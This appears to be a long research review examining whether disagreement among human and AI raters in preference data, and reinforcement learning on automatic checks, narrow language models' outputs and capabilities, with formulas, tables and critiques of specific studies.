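Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average scores with those from six reward models and four AI judges. Across all answers, the correlation was 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for judges. It generally fell when they kept only answers of similar quality, or only those that people disagreed about most. They conclude that both kinds of model are poorly calibrated to human ratings where preferences differ.

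### Worse judgement or a narrower range?

Correlations can fall even if a model's judgement is just as good. Height and weight correlate well among adults in general, but hardly at all among adults within a centimetre of the same height. Selecting answers with similar average ratings has the same effect. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) attributes one of its weak correlations to people and the AI judge both scoring nearly everything close to the maximum.

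A standard formula estimates the size of the effect. If the original correlation is $r$ and the remaining answers have a fraction $u$ of the original spread in human ratings, the new correlation should be

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the average ratings follow a bell curve, the middle 40% have about 30% of the full spread. The formula then predicts that a correlation of 0.33 will fall to 0.10. The table compares such predictions with the reward models' results under one of the study's selection methods.

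| Answers kept | Most similar across all prompts | Predicted from narrower range | Most similar within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The predictions are rough because real ratings don't follow an exact bell curve, but a narrower range could explain most of the drop across prompts. When Jiang and colleagues selected similar answers within each prompt, the reward models' correlation hardly fell. The AI judges' correlation fell somewhat more, from 0.31 to between 0.21 and 0.24. The within-prompt results don't show that reward models can judge equally good answers, because average ratings could still vary from one prompt to another, and much of the correlation may come from that variation.

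The results for divisive answers have a similar problem. One of the study's measures of disagreement is entropy, which is highest when ratings spread evenly over the five scores. Evenly spread ratings average 3, so the answers with the highest entropy tend to have similar averages. On the 30 most divisive answers by this measure, the reward models' correlation was −0.07. When the researchers measured disagreement by the share of people who hadn't given the most common score, the correlation was 0.38, slightly above the figure for the full set. Thirty answers are also too few for a precise estimate.

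Disagreement also makes the human average less reliable. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, shows how to calculate the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of average ratings} - \text{variance due to rater noise}}{\text{variance of average ratings}}}$$

If half the variance in a set of answers' average ratings comes from the chance selection of raters, the ceiling on a model's expected correlation with those averages is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. In Cumlin's example, a model that predicts speech quality had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' ratings overall, but 0.39 on clips with bursts of distortion. The ceiling also fell on those clips, from 0.95 to 0.70, so unreliable ratings explained part of the model's apparent failure.

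A fairer test compares a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, because a narrow range lowers both. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) does this for AI judges, which came close to human levels of agreement on task quality but fell clearly short on subjective criteria. This suggests a real weakness in the judges, although the study had only three raters and nine combinations of dataset and criterion for part of its analysis.

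Jiang and colleagues' main worry is that reward models give very different scores to answers that people like equally. Testing this directly requires measuring the gap between the scores, as *Diverging Preferences* did, rather than a correlation. Its results are therefore better evidence that reward models favour one side too strongly when people disagree.

### Several acceptable answers but one recorded winner

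Raters can also agree that more than one answer is acceptable, which ordinary comparisons can't record. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Three raters might accept either date but all choose 1957 when they have to pick one. The data would then show unanimous support for 1957 but not that the raters also accepted 1963.

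Chua and colleagues studied how often people accept several answers to a prompt when they don't have to choose one. Twenty Malaysian participants read prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, each with answers from three language models. Three participants judged each prompt, marking every answer as acceptable or not and briefly explaining why. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers.

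That figure mainly reflects how readily people accepted answers, which they did in 625 of 963 cases (65%). If each judgement had been independent and random, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. All three people accepted at least two answers on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but gives little evidence that they agree on which ones.

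A rater might also find two answers acceptable and still strongly prefer one, and a forced choice would capture that preference. Asking raters both whether each answer is acceptable and which one they prefer would let a developer distinguish a bad answer from a good one that came second.

Three raters per prompt are too few to estimate how opinion divides. The researchers chose value-laden topics and told participants that there was no single correct answer, which may have encouraged them to accept more. The researchers also didn't train a model, so the study can't show how much forced choice narrows a model's outputs.

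### Tests that separate error from real difference

The most direct way to separate error from real disagreement is to show raters the same comparison twice. Suppose raters have a fixed preference on every pair but randomly record the opposite one 20% of the time. They would repeat their own choices 68% of the time, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Two raters with identical preferences would also agree 68% of the time, and two with opposite preferences would agree 32% of the time.

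If two people disagree on 40% of comparisons, and error alone would have made them disagree on 32%, their real preferences must differ on about 22%. This calculation is simplified, because people make more mistakes on close comparisons, but it shows why developers need repeat ratings to interpret an agreement score.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this kind of check in a study of how similar people find pairs of answers. Raters saw some pairs again after a delay, with the two answers in reverse order, and also rated pairs of identical answers as an attention test. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. But different raters agreed much less about similarity of meaning than about similarity of form (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 versus 0.61). Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all the disagreement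 about meaning, though one point is a generous margin on such a short scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest rewording items and checking whether people take consistent positions on related questions. None of these tests can show whether everyone understands the criterion the same way. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent, so the developer would have to ask them what they meant.

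In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label, without knowing who had written it.

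The annotators stood by 89% of their own labels and reasons. Removing the other 11% raised agreement from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50, so error had caused a good part of the disagreement. But each pair still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from about 1.8, and every remaining label had at least one annotator who had chosen it and still defended it. Keeping only labels that the other annotators approved raised alpha to 0.69, but that step is a kind of majority vote and could remove valid minority readings.

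Some annotators may have changed their minds because another person's reason persuaded them, rather than because they found an error. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank conclude that written reasons help explain disagreement but can't fully separate error from legitimate difference.

Patterns across many items can provide further evidence of whether disagreement is information or error. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to train a classifier to tell which of the four annotators had produced a label and its reason. The classifier was right 57% of the time from a single example and 96% when it averaged 50 examples, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy reflects writing habits such as length, but the annotators also differed in how often they chose each label. A developer can look for such patterns only if the dataset records which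 rater gave each label.

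## Does it matter who the raters are, or whether they are human?

If raters have stable habits of judgement, a developer who hires similar people may never collect some judgements. Different groups of people rate the same answers differently, and training on one group's ratings rather than another's changes a model modestly. But most disagreement is within groups. AI models now supply much of the preference data, and they make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of them is less varied than it looks.

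### Who rated for the early models

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of public documents on six families of models, reports that 75% of the roughly 40 contractors behind InstructGPT were under 35 and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. About 53% were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States. For OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, 21 labellers answered a voluntary survey, and Stiennon and colleagues describe them as more likely to be white and American. Anthropic's first raters all lived in the United States, and 68% were white. Anthropic didn't select them for agreement, hoping that looser criteria would bring in more varied judgements.

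OpenAI tested whether its reward models had learned the tastes of particular labellers. The researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of those in the group left out.

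So the reward models had learned little that was specific to individual labellers. But all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, and any taste they shared would have helped the reward models predict every group's preferences. OpenAI's second, unscreened group of labellers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but they came from the same vendors, so this only partly tested whether the results would hold for a different population.

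### Whose opinions the early models echoed

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 demographic groups of Americans on 1,498 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer and compared these probabilities with the groups' answers.

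Their similarity score takes account of how far apart two answers are on a scale:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{W}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible answers and $W$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average number of steps one set of answers would have to move to match the other. Suppose a question has four possible answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in a group chooses the first and the model always chooses the second, $W$ is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The study averages this similarity over all questions.

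The next table compares the base model davinci with the two later OpenAI models that featured in the early debate about mode collapse. Of the three, only text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
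| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

Santurkar and colleagues found that the base model's answers were about as close to conservatives' as to liberals', while text-davinci-003's were clearly closer to liberals'. They found similar shifts towards the views of educated and wealthy people. But text-davinci-003's answers were further than the base model's from those of every political group, including liberals. It put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden, and a model that concentrates its probability on one answer will match a divided public poorly, whichever answer that is.

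The score can also make a vague model look representative. A small base model called ada scored higher than davinci for all five groups, with 0.822 for moderates. It seems unlikely that ada had learned more about American opinion. A model that spreads its probability over all the answers will score fairly well on questions that divide people, so some of the decline after feedback training may come from the model spreading its probability less evenly, rather than from losing real opinions.

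The study also doesn't show that the raters caused the political shift. The contractors' education fits the shift towards educated people's opinions, but a group drawn largely from Southeast Asia is not an obvious source of American liberal opinions. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and favoured contractors who agreed with them, so the researchers' own views could have reached the model through the raters. The examples written for supervised fine-tuning could also have caused the shift. Separating these causes would require changing the raters while keeping everything else the same.

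Asking the models to answer as a member of a particular group made their answers only modestly more like that group's. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. These models are old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they are among the few models for which researchers know both the opinions in the answers and something about the raters.

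### What developers disclose now

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank conclude that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds or training after 2022. In the documents that Chalkidis surveyed, which run to August 2025, only the 2022 papers from OpenAI and Anthropic gave raters' demographics. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 described 1.4 million human comparisons but not the people who made them. OpenAI published nothing further about hiring raters for GPT-4 or its successors, and Anthropic said only that it worked with several data platforms.

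Chalkidis suggests several reasons, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and the growing use of AI-generated feedback. Whatever the reason, outside researchers who find that a current model is narrow can't check whether its raters were too alike.

Academic research has moved the other way, though unevenly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025, using an AI model to extract the details. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90% of tasks, but their training for only 19% and their language proficiency for 24%. Reporting improved over the period, most quickly before 2022, but was consistently worse when people were evaluating a model's output than when they were building a dataset. The study covered only papers whose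 titles or abstracts mentioned annotation, so the rates for all papers are probably lower.

### Do different groups want different answers?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the source of the value-laden conversations that Karouzos and colleagues used, links every rating to a profile of the rater's background and preferences. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants came from 75 countries and included samples that match the census in Britain and the United States.

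PRISM is less useful for comparing how people from different countries judge the same answer. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, points out that each conversation had only one participant, so no two people rated the same item. If average scores differ between two countries, participants may have different standards, or they may have asked about different things and received answers of different quality. But PRISM does show how a range of people use chatbots in their own way, which a fixed set of prompts can't do.

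Ali and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of American and German raters by giving everyone answers to prompts from the same set, all about gender. The raters scored each answer on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating rather than in points on the scale.

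Ali and colleagues tested whether gender, age, politics and ethnicity affected ratings of each of the five qualities, and found statistically significant effects for only seven of the 20 combinations. Politics had no clear effect on toxicity ratings, for example, and gender had none on ratings of emotional awareness.

The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on white and on Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. These differences were in the same direction across seven underlying models. But switching between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote changed toxicity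 scores more than twice as much as switching between women's and men's ratings.

Liberals and white participants were stricter raters, so the higher emotional awareness scores of models trained on their ratings may not mean that these groups are better at teaching it. A group that approves fewer answers may leave only the clearest examples on the preferred side, which would give the model a stronger training signal even if every group had the same idea of emotional awareness. The scores also came from another AI model, GPT-4o-mini. If its scoring is closer to white liberals' idea of emotional awareness, it would give lower scores to a model that had faithfully learned what other people wanted. Ali and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but this settles the question only if the experts represented all the groups.

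The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour. The researchers didn't measure output diversity, however, so we can't conclude that a single-group pool makes a model's answers more alike. A model could lean towards one group's taste and still give varied answers within it.

### How much do demographic labels explain?

People who share a demographic label still disagree a great deal. Within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues used for training, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, and it was 0.38 for both women and men. A rater pool of only liberals, or only white people, would still be far from consensus.

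People in a group can disagree about individual answers and still differ on average from another group, so low agreement within groups doesn't by itself show that the groups are alike. A better test is whether knowing someone's demographics helps to predict their ratings. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), a model given only the text predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.88 points. Adding the rater's demographics reduced the error by 10%, to 0.79. Adding their answers to survey questions as well brought it to 0.69, 22% below the original. Demographics evidently helped, but most of the error remained.

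Demographic effects can also be small or absent. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) describes a dataset in which 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive comments were. The baseline rating was about 2.0, and women's ratings differed from men's by only 0.02, which could easily have been chance. Race and age had clearer effects. Black participants rated comments 0.18 points more offensive than the baseline group did, and Hispanic participants rated them 0.41 points less offensive. Overall agreement was low (alpha = 0.29).

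The contrast with the 18% gender gap in toxicity ratings may arise because that gap came from prompts about gender. We would expect men and women to differ most on that topic, so the gap is a poor guide to how they would rate a recipe or a piece of code.

Some of the remaining variation comes from traits that developers rarely record. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that personality as well as age affected how people answered questions about hate speech. Extraversion and agreeableness, for instance, were linked to judgments of whether a text made groundless accusations.

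*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. The group labels can also be unreliable. In one large dataset the paper uses, some people reported different ages or other attributes at different times, so the researchers had to assign each of them the value that person had given most often.

A demographically balanced pool of raters can still be alike in ways that affect training. To find out whether raters are too alike, a developer would learn more from comparing their judgments of the same answers than from looking at their backgrounds.

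### Crowd workers and experts

Raters also differ in expertise. Jha used MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. To avoid breaking ties, Jha limited the main analysis to the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other.

Even on these comparatively clear items, the crowd workers and experts gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a smaller dataset with different models, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

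Yet when Jha ranked the six models by how often they won, the judgments of crowd workers and experts gave the same order in both datasets. Many individual differences cancel out in an average, so a developer who only wants to know which of six models people prefer might reasonably hire either group.

The reassurance depends on how far apart the models are. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 points. Two models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so one pair in the MultiPref ranking that was only 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha estimates that if models are spread evenly over the same range, the chance of at least one changing place is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and over 99.9%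 with 20, which is far fewer than public leaderboards often compare.

Some of these differences are due to chance. Two pairs of crowd workers would also sometimes reach opposite verdicts, but the study didn't measure how often. Each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons on average, and by a rough calculation, random disagreement across that many would shift a win rate by about one percentage point. The actual shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so crowd workers and experts probably differed systematically, though six models are too few to be sure.

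A stable ranking gives little assurance about training, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons. If the label on one in eleven clear comparisons depends on whom a developer hired, reward models trained on different raters' labels could learn different preferences from the same answers. Jha suggests this but didn't train any reward models. The differences might partly cancel out in training, as they do in the ranking, or they might all push in one direction, such as towards longer answers.

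### One model as the whole rater pool

Cost is the main reason to replace people with AI raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, estimates that as of 2026 one human preference judgement costs at least a dollar, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, an early method from Anthropic, an AI model compares pairs of answers according to written principles, and its choices become the training labels. By 2024, Meta reported that most of its training data for Llama 3 was model-generated.

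When a single model makes every judgement, the rater pool is as homogeneous as it can be. Suppose people split 60:40 between answers A and B, and an AI rater always picks A. A hundred of its verdicts would all be votes for A, as they would be from a unanimous human panel, and the preference of the 40% who favour B would be missing from the data before any filtering or voting. The AI rater's tastes would also affect the whole dataset. If it prefers text that resembles its own writing, for example, no rater with different tastes would offset that preference.

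AI raters can be inconsistent, although the textbook's rule of thumb is that their preferences are "low-noise and high-bias". Jha had three AI judges compare pairs of answers in both orders, and they reversed their preference in 45%, 25% and 24% of cases. For one judge, changing only the output format changed more than half of its verdicts. These inconsistencies don't reflect different human tastes, so they add noise to the labels without making the pool more varied.

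The same judges agreed with the crowd workers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' on comparisons where the order of the options didn't affect their verdict. With all comparisons included, the gap was 2 to 4 points and less certain. Jha suggests that the judges may have picked up crowd workers' tastes from their own preference training, but couldn't test this without knowing what was in the training data. If Jha is right, replacing people with an AI rater could pass on the tastes of an earlier rater pool that nobody has described.

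Models trained on AI preferences can nevertheless be about as good as those trained on human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), people preferred the model trained with AI feedback to the one trained with human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue. Combining the two kinds of feedback gave no improvement over human feedback alone. But these win rates don't measure which kind narrows outputs more. To test that directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same comparisons, one with human labels and one with AI labels, then sample each repeatedly to see which gives more varied answers. The Olmo 3 models' answers became less varied after DPO with at least some AI judges, but there was no version with human raters to compare them with.

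### How many opinions does a panel of models have?

Using several models as raters may not make the pool much more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In one extreme case, models from Google and a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing the raters with more accurate models might not make them more independent.

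Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven companies' model families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with their majority. The number of independent votes to which the panel is equivalent is

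$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, nine judges count as nine votes. If they are identical, the nine count as one. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

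The panel of nine judges chose the majority answer 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. On a separate test closer to preference rating, in which the judges chose the better of two answers, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

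Mixing judges from different companies helped very little. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, compared with 0.44 for judges from the same company. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement among AI raters from several companies is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it appears, and a developer who filters for it may mostly be selecting answers that fit the models' shared preferences.

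Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as panels of models. The comparison favours people because the human majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people share doesn't count as an error. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random from all those collected for each pair, which removes any tendency of particular people to err together. The gap between people and models may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

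### Can one model stand in for many people?

A developer could also ask one model to judge from several points of view. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study of this approach using tutoring transcripts. Two education experts had labelled 825 tutor statements by teaching move, such as giving a hint or praising the student. The researchers used each expert's doctoral thesis to write a *persona*, a description for the model to adopt. Four models then labelled every statement three times, once with each persona and once with none.

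Changing the persona made little difference to a model's labels. When one model labelled the statements under different personas, or without one, Cohen's kappa between the sets of labels was between about 0.68 and 0.90. When different models used the same persona, it was between 0.48 and 0.64. The real experts initially disagreed on 336 statements (41%), while GPT-4o's labels under their two personas differed on only 110 (13%).

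Two experts in the same field may have had similar theses, and personas from very different walks of life might have varied more. Choosing a label from a list of teaching moves also leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two poems. He and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that the choice of model caused the differences. Still, the personas failed to reproduce a disagreement the researchers knew existed, which is a poor sign for simulating a varied rater pool with one model.

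These results are consistent with the finding that judges from different companies make similar mistakes, because a kappa of 0.48 to 0.64 is still far above chance. Models from different companies can vary more than one model does under different personas and still be much less independent than their number suggests.

Human raters may not be fully independent of AI models either. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected some participants of submitting AI-written metaphors, and paid preference raters could similarly ask a chatbot which answer is better. If they do, a dataset that lists hundreds of people may reflect the preferences of one or two models.

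This kind of dependence could build up over time. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models a cycle in which work people produce with AI becomes training data for the next AI, and outputs grow more alike with each round. In its simulations, people who chose to work without AI brought some variety back. Adding selected human-made data also slowed the loss, especially when it came from people with the most distinctive preferences. The paper studies the text that models learn from rather than ratings, but preferences could narrow in the same way if each generation of models learned them from the one before.

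## Does a model with narrower outputs also lose capability?

When a model seems to stop giving an answer it used to give, the answer may be lost, rare or hidden. If it is lost, the model can't produce it under any conditions. If it is rare, the model still produces it, but too seldom to matter. If it is hidden, the model gives it readily when prompted the right way. Repeating one prompt a few dozen times can produce the same results in all three cases.

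The main dispute is over models that learn mathematics and programming from automatic checks, with no preference raters. This training makes them much more reliable, but often less likely to find a rare solution in hundreds of attempts. In a number puzzle where researchers could list every solution, the models could still produce much of what had disappeared from their outputs. Narrowing harms capability more directly when the task is to produce varied outputs.

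### Counting successes over many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After training, those rates are 90% and 0.01%. The table shows the average pass@k over both problems.

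| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts. At 256 attempts, the trained model has only a 2.5% chance of solving the harder problem, so the ability looks lost, but with 10,000 attempts the chance would be 63%. We therefore can't tell from a low pass@256 whether an ability is lost or just rare, though few users would make enough attempts to notice the difference.

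### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The rewards came from automatic checks, not preference raters, so consensus among raters can't explain the narrowing.

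In one experiment, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics for 450 steps. On new problems of the same kind, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. Over many attempts at the 30 hard problems in AIME 2024, another trained model solved 19, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

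Making the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's recovered only part of the loss. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower. But training a similar model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised its pass@k above the base model's at every $k$ tested, so post-training can add abilities.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that a model given enough attempts can guess a numerical answer by luck. Yue and colleagues had partly addressed this by reading the model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, they found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess will almost never pass all the tests. Guessing may inflate some scores, but it probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

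### Gains hidden by larger losses

Other researchers found the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated it with smaller models, and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that trained models lost more questions than they gained. But a net loss can include real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems dropped out. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on automatic checks.)

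Chen and colleagues blame the loss on too much practice on problems the model can already solve. During training, the model typically tries each problem eight times. If it succeeds once, its chance of success per attempt, $p$, is probably around 1/8. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, pass@256, is then $1 - (7/8)^{256}$, which is almost 1. More practice on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model's answers. Averaged over two tests, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

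Their remedy gives most weight to problems that the model failed in all eight attempts. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at 78.5%, while a standard method lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. Another standard method had higher single-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench, at 39.6%. On AIME 2025, the remedy raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems. Chen and colleagues tested only seven-billion-parameter models with one training set.

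Training can also help with tasks the base model can't do at all. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images failed harder mazes in all 512 attempts, and reinforcement learning brought its success rate on two-turn mazes to about 10%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 when a teacher model first gives guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of the base model's ability.

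### Solutions the model can finish but doesn't start

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the missing solutions in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player might have to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model never found.

Between steps 50 and 275 of reinforcement learning, a small model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions it found over 320 attempts per puzzle fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The researchers then gave the model 28 openings, each the first number and operation of a solution (such as "4 ×"), that had appeared at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. The later model completed them correctly 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier one (47.5%), so it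 could still complete solutions that it no longer started on its own.

Asking for a different method raised the share of solutions found only slightly, from 11.1% to 12.5%. So a prompt can fail to reveal an ability that the model still has. In open-ended writing, by contrast, Verbalized Sampling recovered a good deal of variety.

The model seemed to have completely lost the ability to solve 33 puzzles, which it had solved at step 50 but didn't solve in 2,048 attempts at step 275. Yet when the researchers inserted a workable opening into its failed attempts, it completed a solution with that opening 17.6% of the time, compared with a reference rate of 4.4% based on counting the possible continuations. An opening is a substantial hint in such a short puzzle, but the result suggests that the model still had some ability to solve them.

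A model's outputs can also narrow without the model solving fewer problems. On six mathematics tests, reinforcement learning reduced the variety of first calculations by 30% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 41% in a 14-billion-parameter one. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) stayed at about 75–76% for the smaller model and 77% for the larger.

Zhou and Li also tested checkpoints from Olmo 3, the model family that Karouzos and colleagues had used to study output diversity. The checkpoints include a DPO stage, so the results give some evidence about preference training.

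| Olmo 3 checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 44.7% | 78.1% |
| After DPO | 50.8% | 78.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 82.8% |

DPO made the model more accurate without reducing the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts. This is reassuring for mathematics, where a correct answer usually doesn't depend on taste. The comparison leaves out the base model, so it doesn't show whether SFT reduced the model's capability. It also doesn't show the effect of consensus among raters, because the preference data didn't vary in how much they agreed.

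### Where the dispute stands

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that under certain assumptions, reinforcement learning must make a language model worse at something. Liu treats the model as choosing among fixed strategies, with training changing only how often it uses each one. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, then using one strategy more often means using another less, and the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that require the less-used strategy. If one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every problem, the model can switch to it without getting worse at any of them.

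Liu's theorem explains why narrowing is common, but it doesn't establish that real models must narrow, because the proof doesn't account for a model getting better at carrying out its strategies. In Zhou and Li's experiment, the rate at which the model completed a supplied opening rose from 11.3% to 21.2% during training.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (February 2026), a survey, called the question unresolved and suggested that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Later results mostly fit that view. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and hurts when the correct answer is present but rare. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy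 kept improving.

The original finding holds for many ordinary training runs, but the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model can do no longer holds. Narrowing also happens without preference raters, so a narrow model isn't by itself evidence that its raters agreed too much.

### When variety is the ability

A model can succeed in mathematics by giving the same correct answer every time, but some other tasks require unpredictability. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions, three of them from the Tulu 3 project.

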